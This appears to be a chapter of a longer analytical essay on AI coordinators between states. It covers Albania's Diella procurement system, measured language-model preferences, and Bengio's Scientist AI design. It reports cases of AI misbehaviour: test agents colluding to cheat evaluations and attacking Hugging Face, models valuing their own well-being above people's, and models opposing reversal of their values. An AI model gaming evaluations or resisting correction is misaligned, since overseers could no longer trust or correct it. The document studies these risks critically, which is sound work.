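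Governments might even interfere with the training. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that neither the rules nor the process that produces them is guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour. They add that participants who know the system is learning from them may try to sway it. The people in the 2022 experiments earned up to £8 and had little reason to try, but a finance ministry could assign a department to it. Governments can also coordinate in private, while the four players met in an online lobby and had little chance to do so.

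The parties could also influence a language model by talking to it. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tests language models as allocators of work in a simulated society and reports that threats or temptations in the prompt could shift their allocations towards fairer but less efficient outcomes. That shift was not obviously bad, but an allocator that responds to threats encourages more of them. The 2022 network took only twelve numbers per round as input, so nobody could threaten it, although the parties could have given it false numbers if they had controlled its inputs.

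Finally, states may disagree about what the numbers mean. A coin in the game was worth the same small amount to everyone in the group, but C might argue that its people are hungry, so each unit of harvest does five times as much good there as in A or B. If the coordinator accepts this and multiplies C's figures by five, the sums become 30, 34 and 35, so *Equal* now has the highest sum. The worst-off scores become 6, 7 and 5, so *Mixed* has the highest. *Mixed* also still has the highest product, because multiplying one country's figures by five multiplies every plan's product by five. But the version of the product that measures gains depends on what each country could have had alone, and the countries can argue about that just as easily.

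Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government". They present their system as a way to develop policies, and elected representatives would then decide whether to implement them. No elected body exists to make that decision for a rule that binds every country.

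## Albania's virtual minister for public procurement

Albania has an elected parliament that can decide how to spend public money. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a software system called Diella (Albanian for "sun") the title of minister and a role in awarding state contracts. Awarding contracts is a form of allocation, and the losing firms need a reason to accept the result. The European Commission repeatedly finds corruption in public procurement in Albania, which hopes to join the EU by 2030.

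### From web assistant to minister

Diella began on 19 January 2025 as a talking assistant on e-Albania, the website where citizens obtain official documents. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian) built the assistant with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

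Rama announced Diella's promotion at a meeting of his Socialist Party. According to The Journal, he said it would take all decisions on public tenders, in which firms bid for contracts, and make them "100% corruption-free". MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes his main argument for the system: "she has no personal interests". The argument has some force in a small country. Rama likes to call Albania "a country of cousins", according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, and an official who scores bids there may well be related to a bidder, which a program cannot be.

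On 18 September parliament watched a recorded speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. In a passage quoted by El País, the avatar claims to have no relatives to favour, no friends to give contracts to and no emotions to cloud its judgement, and adds, "My loyalty is mathematical." Yet in a passage quoted in Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, it claims that critics who called it unconstitutional had "hurt" it. Dawn's *'Minister' generated by AI addresses Albania's legislature* (2025) reports that it was unclear who had written the speech or how the video came about. The speech is therefore better evidence of how the government wanted Diella to look than of how the system works.

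bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that opposition deputies shouted and banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The opposition also reasonably asked whom the police would arrest if this minister made a mistake or helped a fraud: "The programmer?" Rama said the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions, which is a much smaller job than taking all decisions on public tenders.

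### The case against the agency's leaders

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime, known as SPAK, took action against eight people. They included AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Both were soon under house arrest. Prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged the agency's tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

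No court has yet ruled on these allegations. bne IntelliNews reported that by August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director and her deputy with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but had not indicted any of the accused. Late that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). The investigation was still open in mid-September.

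The case does not show that anyone tampered with Diella. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and there was no sign that anyone had used its platform for the alleged fraud.

The case draws attention to a conflict of interest that would exist even if a court acquitted everyone. AKSHI awards large contracts and is under the prime minister's authority, as Tirana Times notes. If Diella oversaw every public tender, AKSHI would be operating the system that checks AKSHI's own purchases.

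The government has also given Diella tasks that are hard to reconcile with neutrality. In a speech published by the Albanian Council of Ministers, Rama told parliament that Diella would have an "accelerator", a programme that would build companies with the state as a shareholder. If one of those companies bid for a public contract, Diella would be overseeing a tender that included a company from its own programme. bne IntelliNews' *Albania’s AI minister ‘pregnant’ with 83 children, PM says* (2025) reported that Rama announced in October 2025 that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each lawmaker in the ruling party. The assistants may be useful and harmless, but an opposition deputy would be unlikely to consider Diella and its assistants impartial.

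### What Diella has decided

Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders. In September 2026 the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, Reida Kashta, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development". Officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that Diella was essentially a standard online service with a human face and a name. Another expert, Besmir Semanaj, told DW there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Diella did produce the 36,000 stamped documents, but issuing a document that a citizen has requested is very different from choosing between rival firms.

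Early plans also gave Diella less power than its title suggests. Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, said it would work at four stages of a tender: drafting the contract terms, specifying who may bid, setting the price limit and verifying documents. These stages did not include choosing the winner, and a human expert would sign off on each one.

In November 2026 Rama presented a broader plan, set out in the government Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Ministries would be able to buy through one specialised body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, with advice from UNOPS, the UN agency that handles procurement. Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. It would also oversee technical specifications, price limits and bid evaluation.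 The government's summary states that humans will still make the decisions. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", to work alongside Diella, according to 24 Ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

The government's target for bringing AI into the tender process is almost certainly autumn 2027. The government's own account, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives that date as the target of the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, and Rama said in November 2026 that the government was only then ready to start building the new system. A headline of 7 October 2026, ABC News (Albania)'s *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), reports that Ibrahimaj promised a start "within autumn", which suggests 2026.

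Rama also gave figures to show that Albanian procurement had already improved. Contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. Diella did not contribute to these results, because it was not yet working on tenders. The figures are also weak evidence about rigging, because a tender still counts as competitive if officials write the requirements to suit one firm and two others bid with no chance of winning.

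### Where an interest could enter

Suppose a ministry wants to buy software for its hospitals, and two firms bid. Firm X is cheaper and Firm Y has more experience. Each firm gets a score out of 100 for price and another for experience, and its total depends on how much each score counts.

| | Price score | Experience score | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
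| **Firm X** | 100 | 70 | **91** | 88 |
| **Firm Y** | 90 | 90 | 90 | **90** |

A program with no interests would score the bids correctly whatever weights it was given, but whoever sets the weights for price and experience can decide the winner. Publishing the weights before the bids arrive makes this harder, though an official who knows the market can often guess which firm will be cheap and which will be experienced.

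A specification can determine the outcome before any bids are scored. If the ministry requires five previous government contracts and X has only four, X never gets a score. An AI could help by comparing each draft specification with thousands of earlier tenders and flagging requirements that only one firm could meet. It would still need instructions about which requirements were suspicious, and an official would have to act on the warning.

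A new system trained on old contracts can keep favoring the firms that profited from them. Suppose firms have been charging the state 130 for work worth 100. A program that learns normal prices from those contracts will set the price limit near 130, and the overcharging will look normal. Tirana Times reports that companies that won AKSHI contracts tended to have very high profit margins. There may be innocent reasons for that, but it would be unwise to use those contracts as a guide to fair prices without checking them first.

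Who has access to the bids also matters, because anyone who can read them before the deadline can tell a favored bidder what price to beat. The planned business files would make access more valuable because they would bring together information about every competitor.

Some interference would happen outside the software. If the prosecutors are right about the kidnapping, someone used threats to stop a competitor from challenging the results. In the next tender, an AI could rank all the bids fairly and the result could still be corrupt, because the best firm was too frightened to bid.

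Finally, someone must be able to switch the system off. Albania's Constitutional Court says institutions need the power to suspend an AI system when there is a risk that someone has manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). That is sensible, but a minister who could suspend Diella whenever it flagged a friend's bid would control the results without changing any code. An outside body could approve each suspension, or at least see a record of it. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable but has not fully explained how it will oversee tenders.

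SPAK's prosecutors presumably have relatives, but they have charged the leaders of an agency under the prime minister's authority and accused his deputy, Belinda Balluku, of violating equality in public tenders. Whatever the courts decide, this suggests that SPAK can act against the government's interests. Diella has no relatives, but the prime minister is responsible for setting it up and running it.

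### Whom would the police arrest?

That responsibility comes from two presidential decrees of September 2025. They did not settle who would answer for a particular decision by Diella, and ABC Color reported that a year later the government had still not named anyone legally responsible. Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees.

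The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). It held that it could not review the decrees in this way because they were instructions to one person, the prime minister, and not general rules. It also held that the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute about the powers of state institutions. As ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out, the rejection does not mean the court found Diella's appointment constitutional.

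The court's reasoning nevertheless largely answers the opposition's question. The court described Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality, is not a member of the cabinet and cannot act independently. It said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend or transfer a public power. Responsibility stays with the official or body to whom the law gave that power, and using the technology does not excuse them from it. Two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have decided the case on its merits. In their view, a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, so presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image.

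In a fraud, then, the police would look for the person who committed it, such as an official who rigged the weights, an engineer who altered the data or a bidder who bribed either of them. It is harder to say what should happen when nobody meant any harm. If an official approves a ranking with a hidden error and the best firm loses, there may be no crime, but the firm needs someone who can explain the decision and reverse it. MIR Online argues that Albania offers no clear way to appeal against decisions influenced by AI and lacks the capacity to audit such systems. The official who signed would be responsible on paper, but might have had no practical way of finding the error. A human arbitrator who signs an award drafted by an AI faces the same difficulty.

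European law may eventually require more. According to MIR Online, the EU's 2024 AI Act treats decision tools in the public sector as "high-risk" and requires human oversight, transparency and an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights. This is slightly too broad, because the Act lists high-risk uses individually and does not name public procurement. Whether its strictest duties would cover Diella may therefore depend on what the finished system does. The Act does not yet bind Albania, but the country could adopt the same duties voluntarily. They would give a losing bidder more information for challenging a decision, but would not by themselves make Diella's operator independent of the government whose contracts it checks.

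## What language models already prefer

Training can leave a language model with preferences that nobody intended. Diella's avatar told the Albanian parliament that it had no relatives to favour, but a program with such preferences can still favour some people over others. A coordinator built on such a model could bring those preferences to every dispute it handled.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose one outcome from each of thousands of pairs to look for preferences in *Utility Engineering*. In this research, a model "prefers" an outcome if it picks it more often than the alternative, which leaves open whether the model wants anything. The researchers concluded that the more capable models have coherent value systems, some of them alarming. Critics reply that the method itself produces much of this result.

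### From choices to a scale

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, including a gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and Japanese citizenship for some AIs. In each question, they gave the model two outcomes and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

The researchers asked each question with the two outcomes in both orders, because some models keep answering "A" regardless of which outcome it stands for. Such a model picks each outcome half the time, so the researchers count it as indifferent.

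They then give every outcome a score, called its utility, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often the model picks the higher-scoring outcome. The Habermas Machine's second model scored statements in much the same way. Here each score is the average of a bell curve, which allows for some inconsistency in the model's choices. If outcomes *x* and *y* have averages *μ* and spreads *σ*, the chance of picking *x* is Φ((*μx* − *μy*)/√(*σx*² + *σy*²)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. When the square root equals 1, the chance of picking *x* is 50% if the scores are equal, 69% if *x* scores half a point higher, and 84% if it scores a full point higher.

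A set of scores can predict a model's choices well only if the model's preferences are coherent. The model must be able to compare any two outcomes, and its preferences must not run in a circle, unlike the majority's when Ann, Ben and Cara ranked their three statements. If a model compared three outcomes two at a time and chose at random, its choices would form a circle a quarter of the time. The largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. More capable models, as measured by an exam-style benchmark, were also more decisive, and a single scale predicted their choices better.

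A model's preferences can be perfectly coherent and still unfair, as they would be if it always put Japan first. Coherence may even make a bias more harmful, because random errors tend to even out over many disputes, while a coherent bias hurts the same party every time.

### An exchange rate from invented choices

Mazeika and colleagues used the scores to calculate exchange rates, or how much of one outcome an agent would give up for another. Suppose a model compares outcomes in which doctors save people in country A or country B, and the square root in the formula is always 1.

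| The model's choice | How often | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| **100 lives in A over 10 in A** | 84% | 1 |
| **100 lives in B over 10 in B** | 84% | 1 |
| **10 lives in B over 10 in A** | 69% | 0.5 |

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's scores usually rise with the logarithm of the number of people saved, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Here, it adds one point in either country, and saving people in B instead of A adds half a point. Making up that half point takes about 3.2 times as many people in A (the square root of ten). The model therefore treats saving 32 people in A as equal to saving 10 in B, although nobody asked it to make that comparison.

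Researchers can also test the scale's predictions. The scale places 100 lives in A half a point above 10 in B, so the model should choose the 100 lives 69% of the time. If it chose them only 40% of the time, a single scale would describe its preferences poorly.

A large exchange rate can come from a weak response to the number of people saved rather than a strong preference between countries. Suppose the model chose 100 lives over 10 in the same country only 69% of the time, and everything else stayed the same. A tenfold increase in lives saved would then add half a point, so it would take 100 lives in A to match 10 in B, and the exchange rate would rise from about three to ten. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises its exchange rates by their medians because they are skewed and have no upper limit, which seems wise.

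### Whose lives, and the model's own

The choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. In a comparison of religions, ten Christian lives were worth about one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

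The wording of the question makes these figures harder to interpret. A model that chooses between two states of the world is not quite deciding whom to rescue, because each state can imply other facts. If you heard that doctors in Norway had cured a thousand people of malaria, you might worry about how malaria had reached Norway more than you welcomed the cures. This matters less for illnesses that are common everywhere, but a low score for an outcome still doesn't necessarily mean that the model places a low value on the people in it.

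Mazeika and colleagues also compared how models value the well-being of people and AIs, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one equals a year of full health). GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and valued other AIs' well-being above that of some people. In a separate test, the researchers described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. More reassuringly, they also tended to disfavour outcomes that gave an AI power through force.

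A coordinator that valued its own survival would have a stake in every agreement about its mandate. However, Mazeika and colleagues show only that today's models choose against changes to their values on a questionnaire, and do not claim that the models resist such changes.

Larger models also had more similar preferences, even when different companies built them. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. AI companies negotiating a pause would therefore gain less from requiring several models to agree.

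### Allowing the answer "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of nationalities came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare the same countries on two rating scales. It again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

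They found similar instability in other tests of five leading models. They reversed the order of the answers to opinion-survey questions, or asked for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had models compare job-application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposing cultural values. Telling a model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed its preferences among the same letters on three of the six cultural dimensions.

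*Utility Engineering* contains a partial answer. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and in the middle of long software tasks, and the models ranked the outcomes in much the same order each time. They also point out that their method can detect indifference. If GPT-4o had no preference between countries, its forced choices should average 50% across both orders of the options, but they did not. Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both orders and still found a ranking on the four-point scale.

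So both results can be right, because GPT-4o leans towards some countries when it has to choose and responds that it is neutral when allowed to. The test by Khan and colleagues shows that the ten-to-one figure describes how the model behaves in one kind of situation. It doesn't show that the figure is wrong, because, as they acknowledge, they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates.

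The coordinator's job determines which situation matters more. A mediator can tell two states that it has no preference between them and let them decide. An allocator with one hospital ship and two earthquakes has to choose where to send the ship, so its forced choices matter more.

### Newer models in different settings

The basic finding about coherence has held up since the early results, which came from models that are now at least two years old. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They asked about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. A single scale for each topic predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to build it. This supports the claim that models have consistent rankings, but it does not support any particular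 exchange rate from 2025.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task around the question, a tougher test than adding typing errors. Five models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no surrounding task. The models mostly kept the same broad order among types of outcome, but the median exchange rate shifted by a factor of 2.47 between settings. A shift that large could turn a rate of two to one into about five to one, or into slightly less than one to one.

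Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most advanced of the five models, was the most sensitive to the setting when ranking countries. Its rankings differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings, versus 15 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result complicates the idea that more capable models have more settled values. A model's preferences can be highly consistent within each setting and still differ between settings.

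This makes a coordinator harder to test. The parties might check its preferences with plain questions and find them acceptable, but its preferences could be different when it drafts a treaty or a press statement, so they would have to test it on the tasks it would be given.

### Towards the developer's country

A government would probably worry most that a foreign company's AI would favour that company's country. The available evidence doesn't show a simple home bias. GPT-4o ranked American lives near the bottom, even though OpenAI is American.

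Trhlik and colleagues asked language models which of two countries had better "vibes", cooler people, more beautiful people or a more interesting culture. An earlier audit had found that ChatGPT favoured the Global North, meaning mainly rich Western countries, and had suggested that models from elsewhere might differ. On these subjective questions, Claude from the United States, Mistral from France and Qwen from China all favoured the Global South. The study counts China as part of the Global South, so Qwen's result could partly reflect favouritism towards its home country, but that can't explain the results for Claude and Mistral.

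A diplomat cannot infer from any of this what a model would do in a border dispute involving its developer's government, because liking a country's culture is very different from accepting its territorial claims.

Models may also treat countries alike because they misunderstand them. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared the values that models attributed to various countries with survey data. The models gave similar answers for different countries, near the middle of almost every scale and far from the survey figures. Khan and colleagues similarly found that people in one country were, on average, a better guide to opinion in a second country than a model instructed to answer as someone from that second country. A coordinator with this weakness might offer every country the same compromise and consider it fair, even if one cared mostly about water and another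 about prestige.

### Between political sides

Mazeika and colleagues tested language models' preferences on 150 policy proposals for the United States, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They then mapped the models alongside simulated politicians, placing those with similar preferences close together. Most models formed a tight cluster on the left. The map may be inaccurate because another language model supplied the politicians' preferences. Rival companies' models had similar views, which suggests that developers' ideology was not the main cause of those views.

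AI companies test their models for political even-handedness. Anthropic sends a model pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy, and compares how helpful the replies are. OpenAI asks about the same topic in neutral and politically loaded language and checks whether the answers stay objective. In 2025 both companies reported good results for their latest models, but they had designed the tests themselves and used language models to mark the answers.

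Outside checks that year were less favorable. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked thousands of Americans to rate models' answers to political questions. People generally thought the answers leaned left, including many Democrats. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can argue well for either side and still favor one. A company's paired essays test how well the model argues each side, which is most of what a facilitator does. An arbitrator also has to pick a winner, and a model that passed the essay test could still consistently pick the same side.

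### Towards text written by AI

A bias towards AI-written text could affect disputes that have nothing to do with nationality or politics. Walter Laurito and colleagues tested for this bias in a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had language models choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the option with the AI-written description more often than human judges did.

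The comparison with people matters because an AI's description might simply be better. The gap suggests that quality alone doesn't explain the models' choices, but the study used only a few human judges and models that are now old. Newer models could do better or worse.

The risk for a coordinator is that a party could gain an advantage without having a stronger case. Suppose two firms make equally good bids for a hospital contract, and one has a chatbot rewrite its bid. If the AI that scores the bids favours the chatbot's style, the other firm loses because it wrote its own bid. That firm could start using a chatbot too, but a poor country's delegation in a similar position might not have access to the same model, or might not know that using it mattered. The parties could reduce this risk by having the same software convert every submission into a standard format before anyone assesses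 it.

### Retraining towards a citizens' assembly

If a model has unwelcome preferences, its developer can try to change them. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using a simulated citizens' assembly as their standard. Real assemblies bring together ordinary people, chosen partly by lottery, to study and discuss a question. In the simulation, a larger language model played six American citizens for each question, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details from US census records, and each citizen voted for one of two outcomes.

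The researchers then trained the small model on about 10,000 questions to match the simulated votes. On questions it had not seen, it agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2%. It also moved away from the cluster on the left of the political map.

It is less clear that the new preferences were fairer. No real citizens took part, whereas the 200 people in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly gave their own opinions. The simulated citizens didn't discuss anything before voting. They were also all American, so even if they matched real Americans' views perfectly, other countries would have little reason to trust the result.

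The instructions to the simulated citizens also influenced the outcome. The researchers randomly assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans, and told the model not to give Democrats far-left views or Republicans moderate ones. Both instructions push the assembly to the right. There may have been a good reason for this, such as correcting the larger model's own leanings, but these two sentences in the prompt helped determine what counted as the public's view.

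The experiment also shows that changing a model's preferences takes little work. A developer who can shift them towards those of a citizens' assembly can shift them just as easily towards those of a government or a paying client. The parties to an agreement would want to control who may retrain their coordinator, and to repeat their tests after each retraining.

### From preferences to actions

The evidence so far covers only what models choose when asked. Such a preference is a personal agenda only if it also guides what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60% of the time. That is some evidence that the preferences extend beyond answering "A" or "B", but the fire was hypothetical and the question still asked for a preference.

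Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They had each model write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other language models then compared the texts without being told which outcome was at stake.

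The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, since their texts won 76.8% of the time when they were explicitly told to try hard. But texts written to earn money for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts written for no cause. The researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this result may reflect safety training more than the models' individual rankings.

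These results make it less likely that a model which favours B would put more effort into B's side of a treaty. They are less reassuring about a coordinator's other work, much of which is choosing. An arbitrator that leans towards B in close cases harms A even if it puts the same effort into every ruling. An allocator's work is close to advising on donations, and Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did show up in such advice and in which requests they refused.

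Models can also develop harmful aims while carrying out a task, as theorists have long predicted, and a questionnaire about countries or policies might never detect those aims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR. They judged that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to pass the test and did not require any hostility towards the company.

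## Designs for an AI with no goals of its own

Theorists have worried for years about aims that arise from the task itself, as the aim behind the attack on Hugging Face seems to have done. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has reasons to protect itself, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal. Nick Bostrom extended the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same instrumental goals. An instrumental goal matters only as a step towards another goal.

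A coordinator whose only goal was to reduce border clashes would do better with more sensors, wider powers and no end date to its mandate, so it could end up seeking them. Designers have tried to avoid this problem by building systems that either have no goals or let people correct them.

### Do most goals favour staying on?

Alexander Turner and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a coordinator can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about whichever of four treaties it ranks highest. For every goal that ranks shutdown first, swapping shutdown with each treaty in turn gives four goals that rank a treaty first. If all rankings are equally likely, four goals in five therefore favour staying on. The paper proves that in a wide class of decision problems, most goals favour keeping more outcomes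 available.

Counting possible goals isn't a way to estimate which goals training will produce. A developer might deliberately train a system to accept shutdown, even if that goal is rare among the possible ones. The theorem also describes agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and trained systems don't.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raised a different objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Using decision theory, he found that a rational agent with random desires tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more options later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He concluded that these tendencies give only weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

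This is a good reply to anyone who predicts disaster from the theorem alone. It is less reassuring about a coordinator, because a coordinator's goal would not be random. Resources and continued operation would make it easier to keep the peace for decades among states that would rather cheat. Even the tendencies Gallow did find would be a problem, since the parties would struggle to correct a coordinator that protected its present aims.

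### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind today's models, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build an AI without goals of its own. He told Fortune he was now convinced that people can build AI with no hidden goals or agenda, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports. He and his colleagues had proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would propose theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. LawZero treats agency as a mixture of intelligence, the ability to act on the world and the pursuit of goals. It wants a very intelligent system with little ability to act and no goals.

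In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace unwanted goals in current models to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that people approve of, which teaches models to influence people. Imitation may also explain some of the preferences researchers have measured in current models.

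Scientist AI would learn from the same writing in a different way. If A announces that it has closed a missile plant, an ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like the announcement. Scientist AI would record only that A made the announcement, and would estimate how likely it is that the plant has closed.

Suppose the chance that the plant had closed was 50% before the announcement. A would certainly announce a real closure, but if the plant were still running, there is an 80% chance that A would announce a closure anyway. The announcement therefore raises the estimate only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 56%. A satellite then finds the site cold, which is 90% likely if the plant is closed and 20% likely if it is running. This raises the estimate to 85%.

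In the 2026 version of the design, the Predictor gives the probabilities. It can answer directly or use an Explainer, which suggests facts that might matter. If someone asks whether A will break the treaty within a year, the Explainer might suggest that the plant is still running. If the Predictor gives a 15% chance that the plant is running, and puts the chance of a breach at 60% if it is running and 10% if it is closed, the weighted average is about 18%. People can read the suggested fact and the probabilities to see where the answer came from.

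Neither part is supposed to have goals, because training never rewards either one for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. If two versions of the Predictor explain the data equally well, the training process must not prefer one because governments that consult it would be more likely to make peace. Developers also may not choose the version whose forecasts turn out better in use, since a system selected that way might learn to make the world easier to forecast. They can, however, add what happened to the data for a later training run.

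Separate code, the guardrail, controls whether the system releases an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and if it does not, then blocks the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set threshold. For a harm with probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An answer that raises the chance of war from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

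People have to specify the harm and set the threshold. A might count any war as a harm, while B might think a permanent occupation worse than a short war, so they would have to negotiate the guardrail before using it. The design also assumes that silence is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis, and such situations are common in diplomacy.

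### The safety argument and its gaps

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. For a harmful plan to pass the guardrail, the Predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and consistently. Bengio and colleagues argue that such Predictors are very rare among those that fit the data equally well, and that training does not favor them.

Under their main theorem, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

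Those figures are invented, and the paper gives no real ones. The theorem assumes that *C* is not large. The case for that assumption rests mainly on consequence invariance, which Bengio and colleagues admit is hard to verify by testing a system from outside. They specify what sorting claims from facts has to achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also accept that a hidden goal-seeking process could form inside the network, though they expect it to leave traces in the Explainer's suggestions or in a pattern of errors.

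Even the formal definition of consequence invariance would allow a mediator to favour compromise. In one of the paper's examples, the system's published predictions influence a number that moves up or down a line. The definition rules out a Predictor that pushes the number towards +5 from both sides, but allows one that pushes it towards zero, because that pull is symmetric around zero. If A's demands were at one end of the line and B's at the other, the definition would exclude a system that steered towards A but not one that steered towards the middle. Steering towards the middle may be harmless, but the parties might not have agreed to it.

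A government would find it easier to interfere with the data. The safety argument assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the answers. If A hands over every report of B's violations but few reports of its own violations, even an honest Predictor will overestimate B's share of the blame.

Scientist AI also would not settle what is fair. It would record "torture is wrong" as a particular person's statement, and Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that it would find the moral truth. It could forecast the harvests under the three plans for sharing a river, but A, B and C would still have to decide whether the total harvest or the worst-off country mattered more.

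### What LawZero has built

In December 2026, LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development. In July, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 people and had not decided what its final product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could attach to other companies' models. At the end of July, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing power to help train and evaluate parts of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026).

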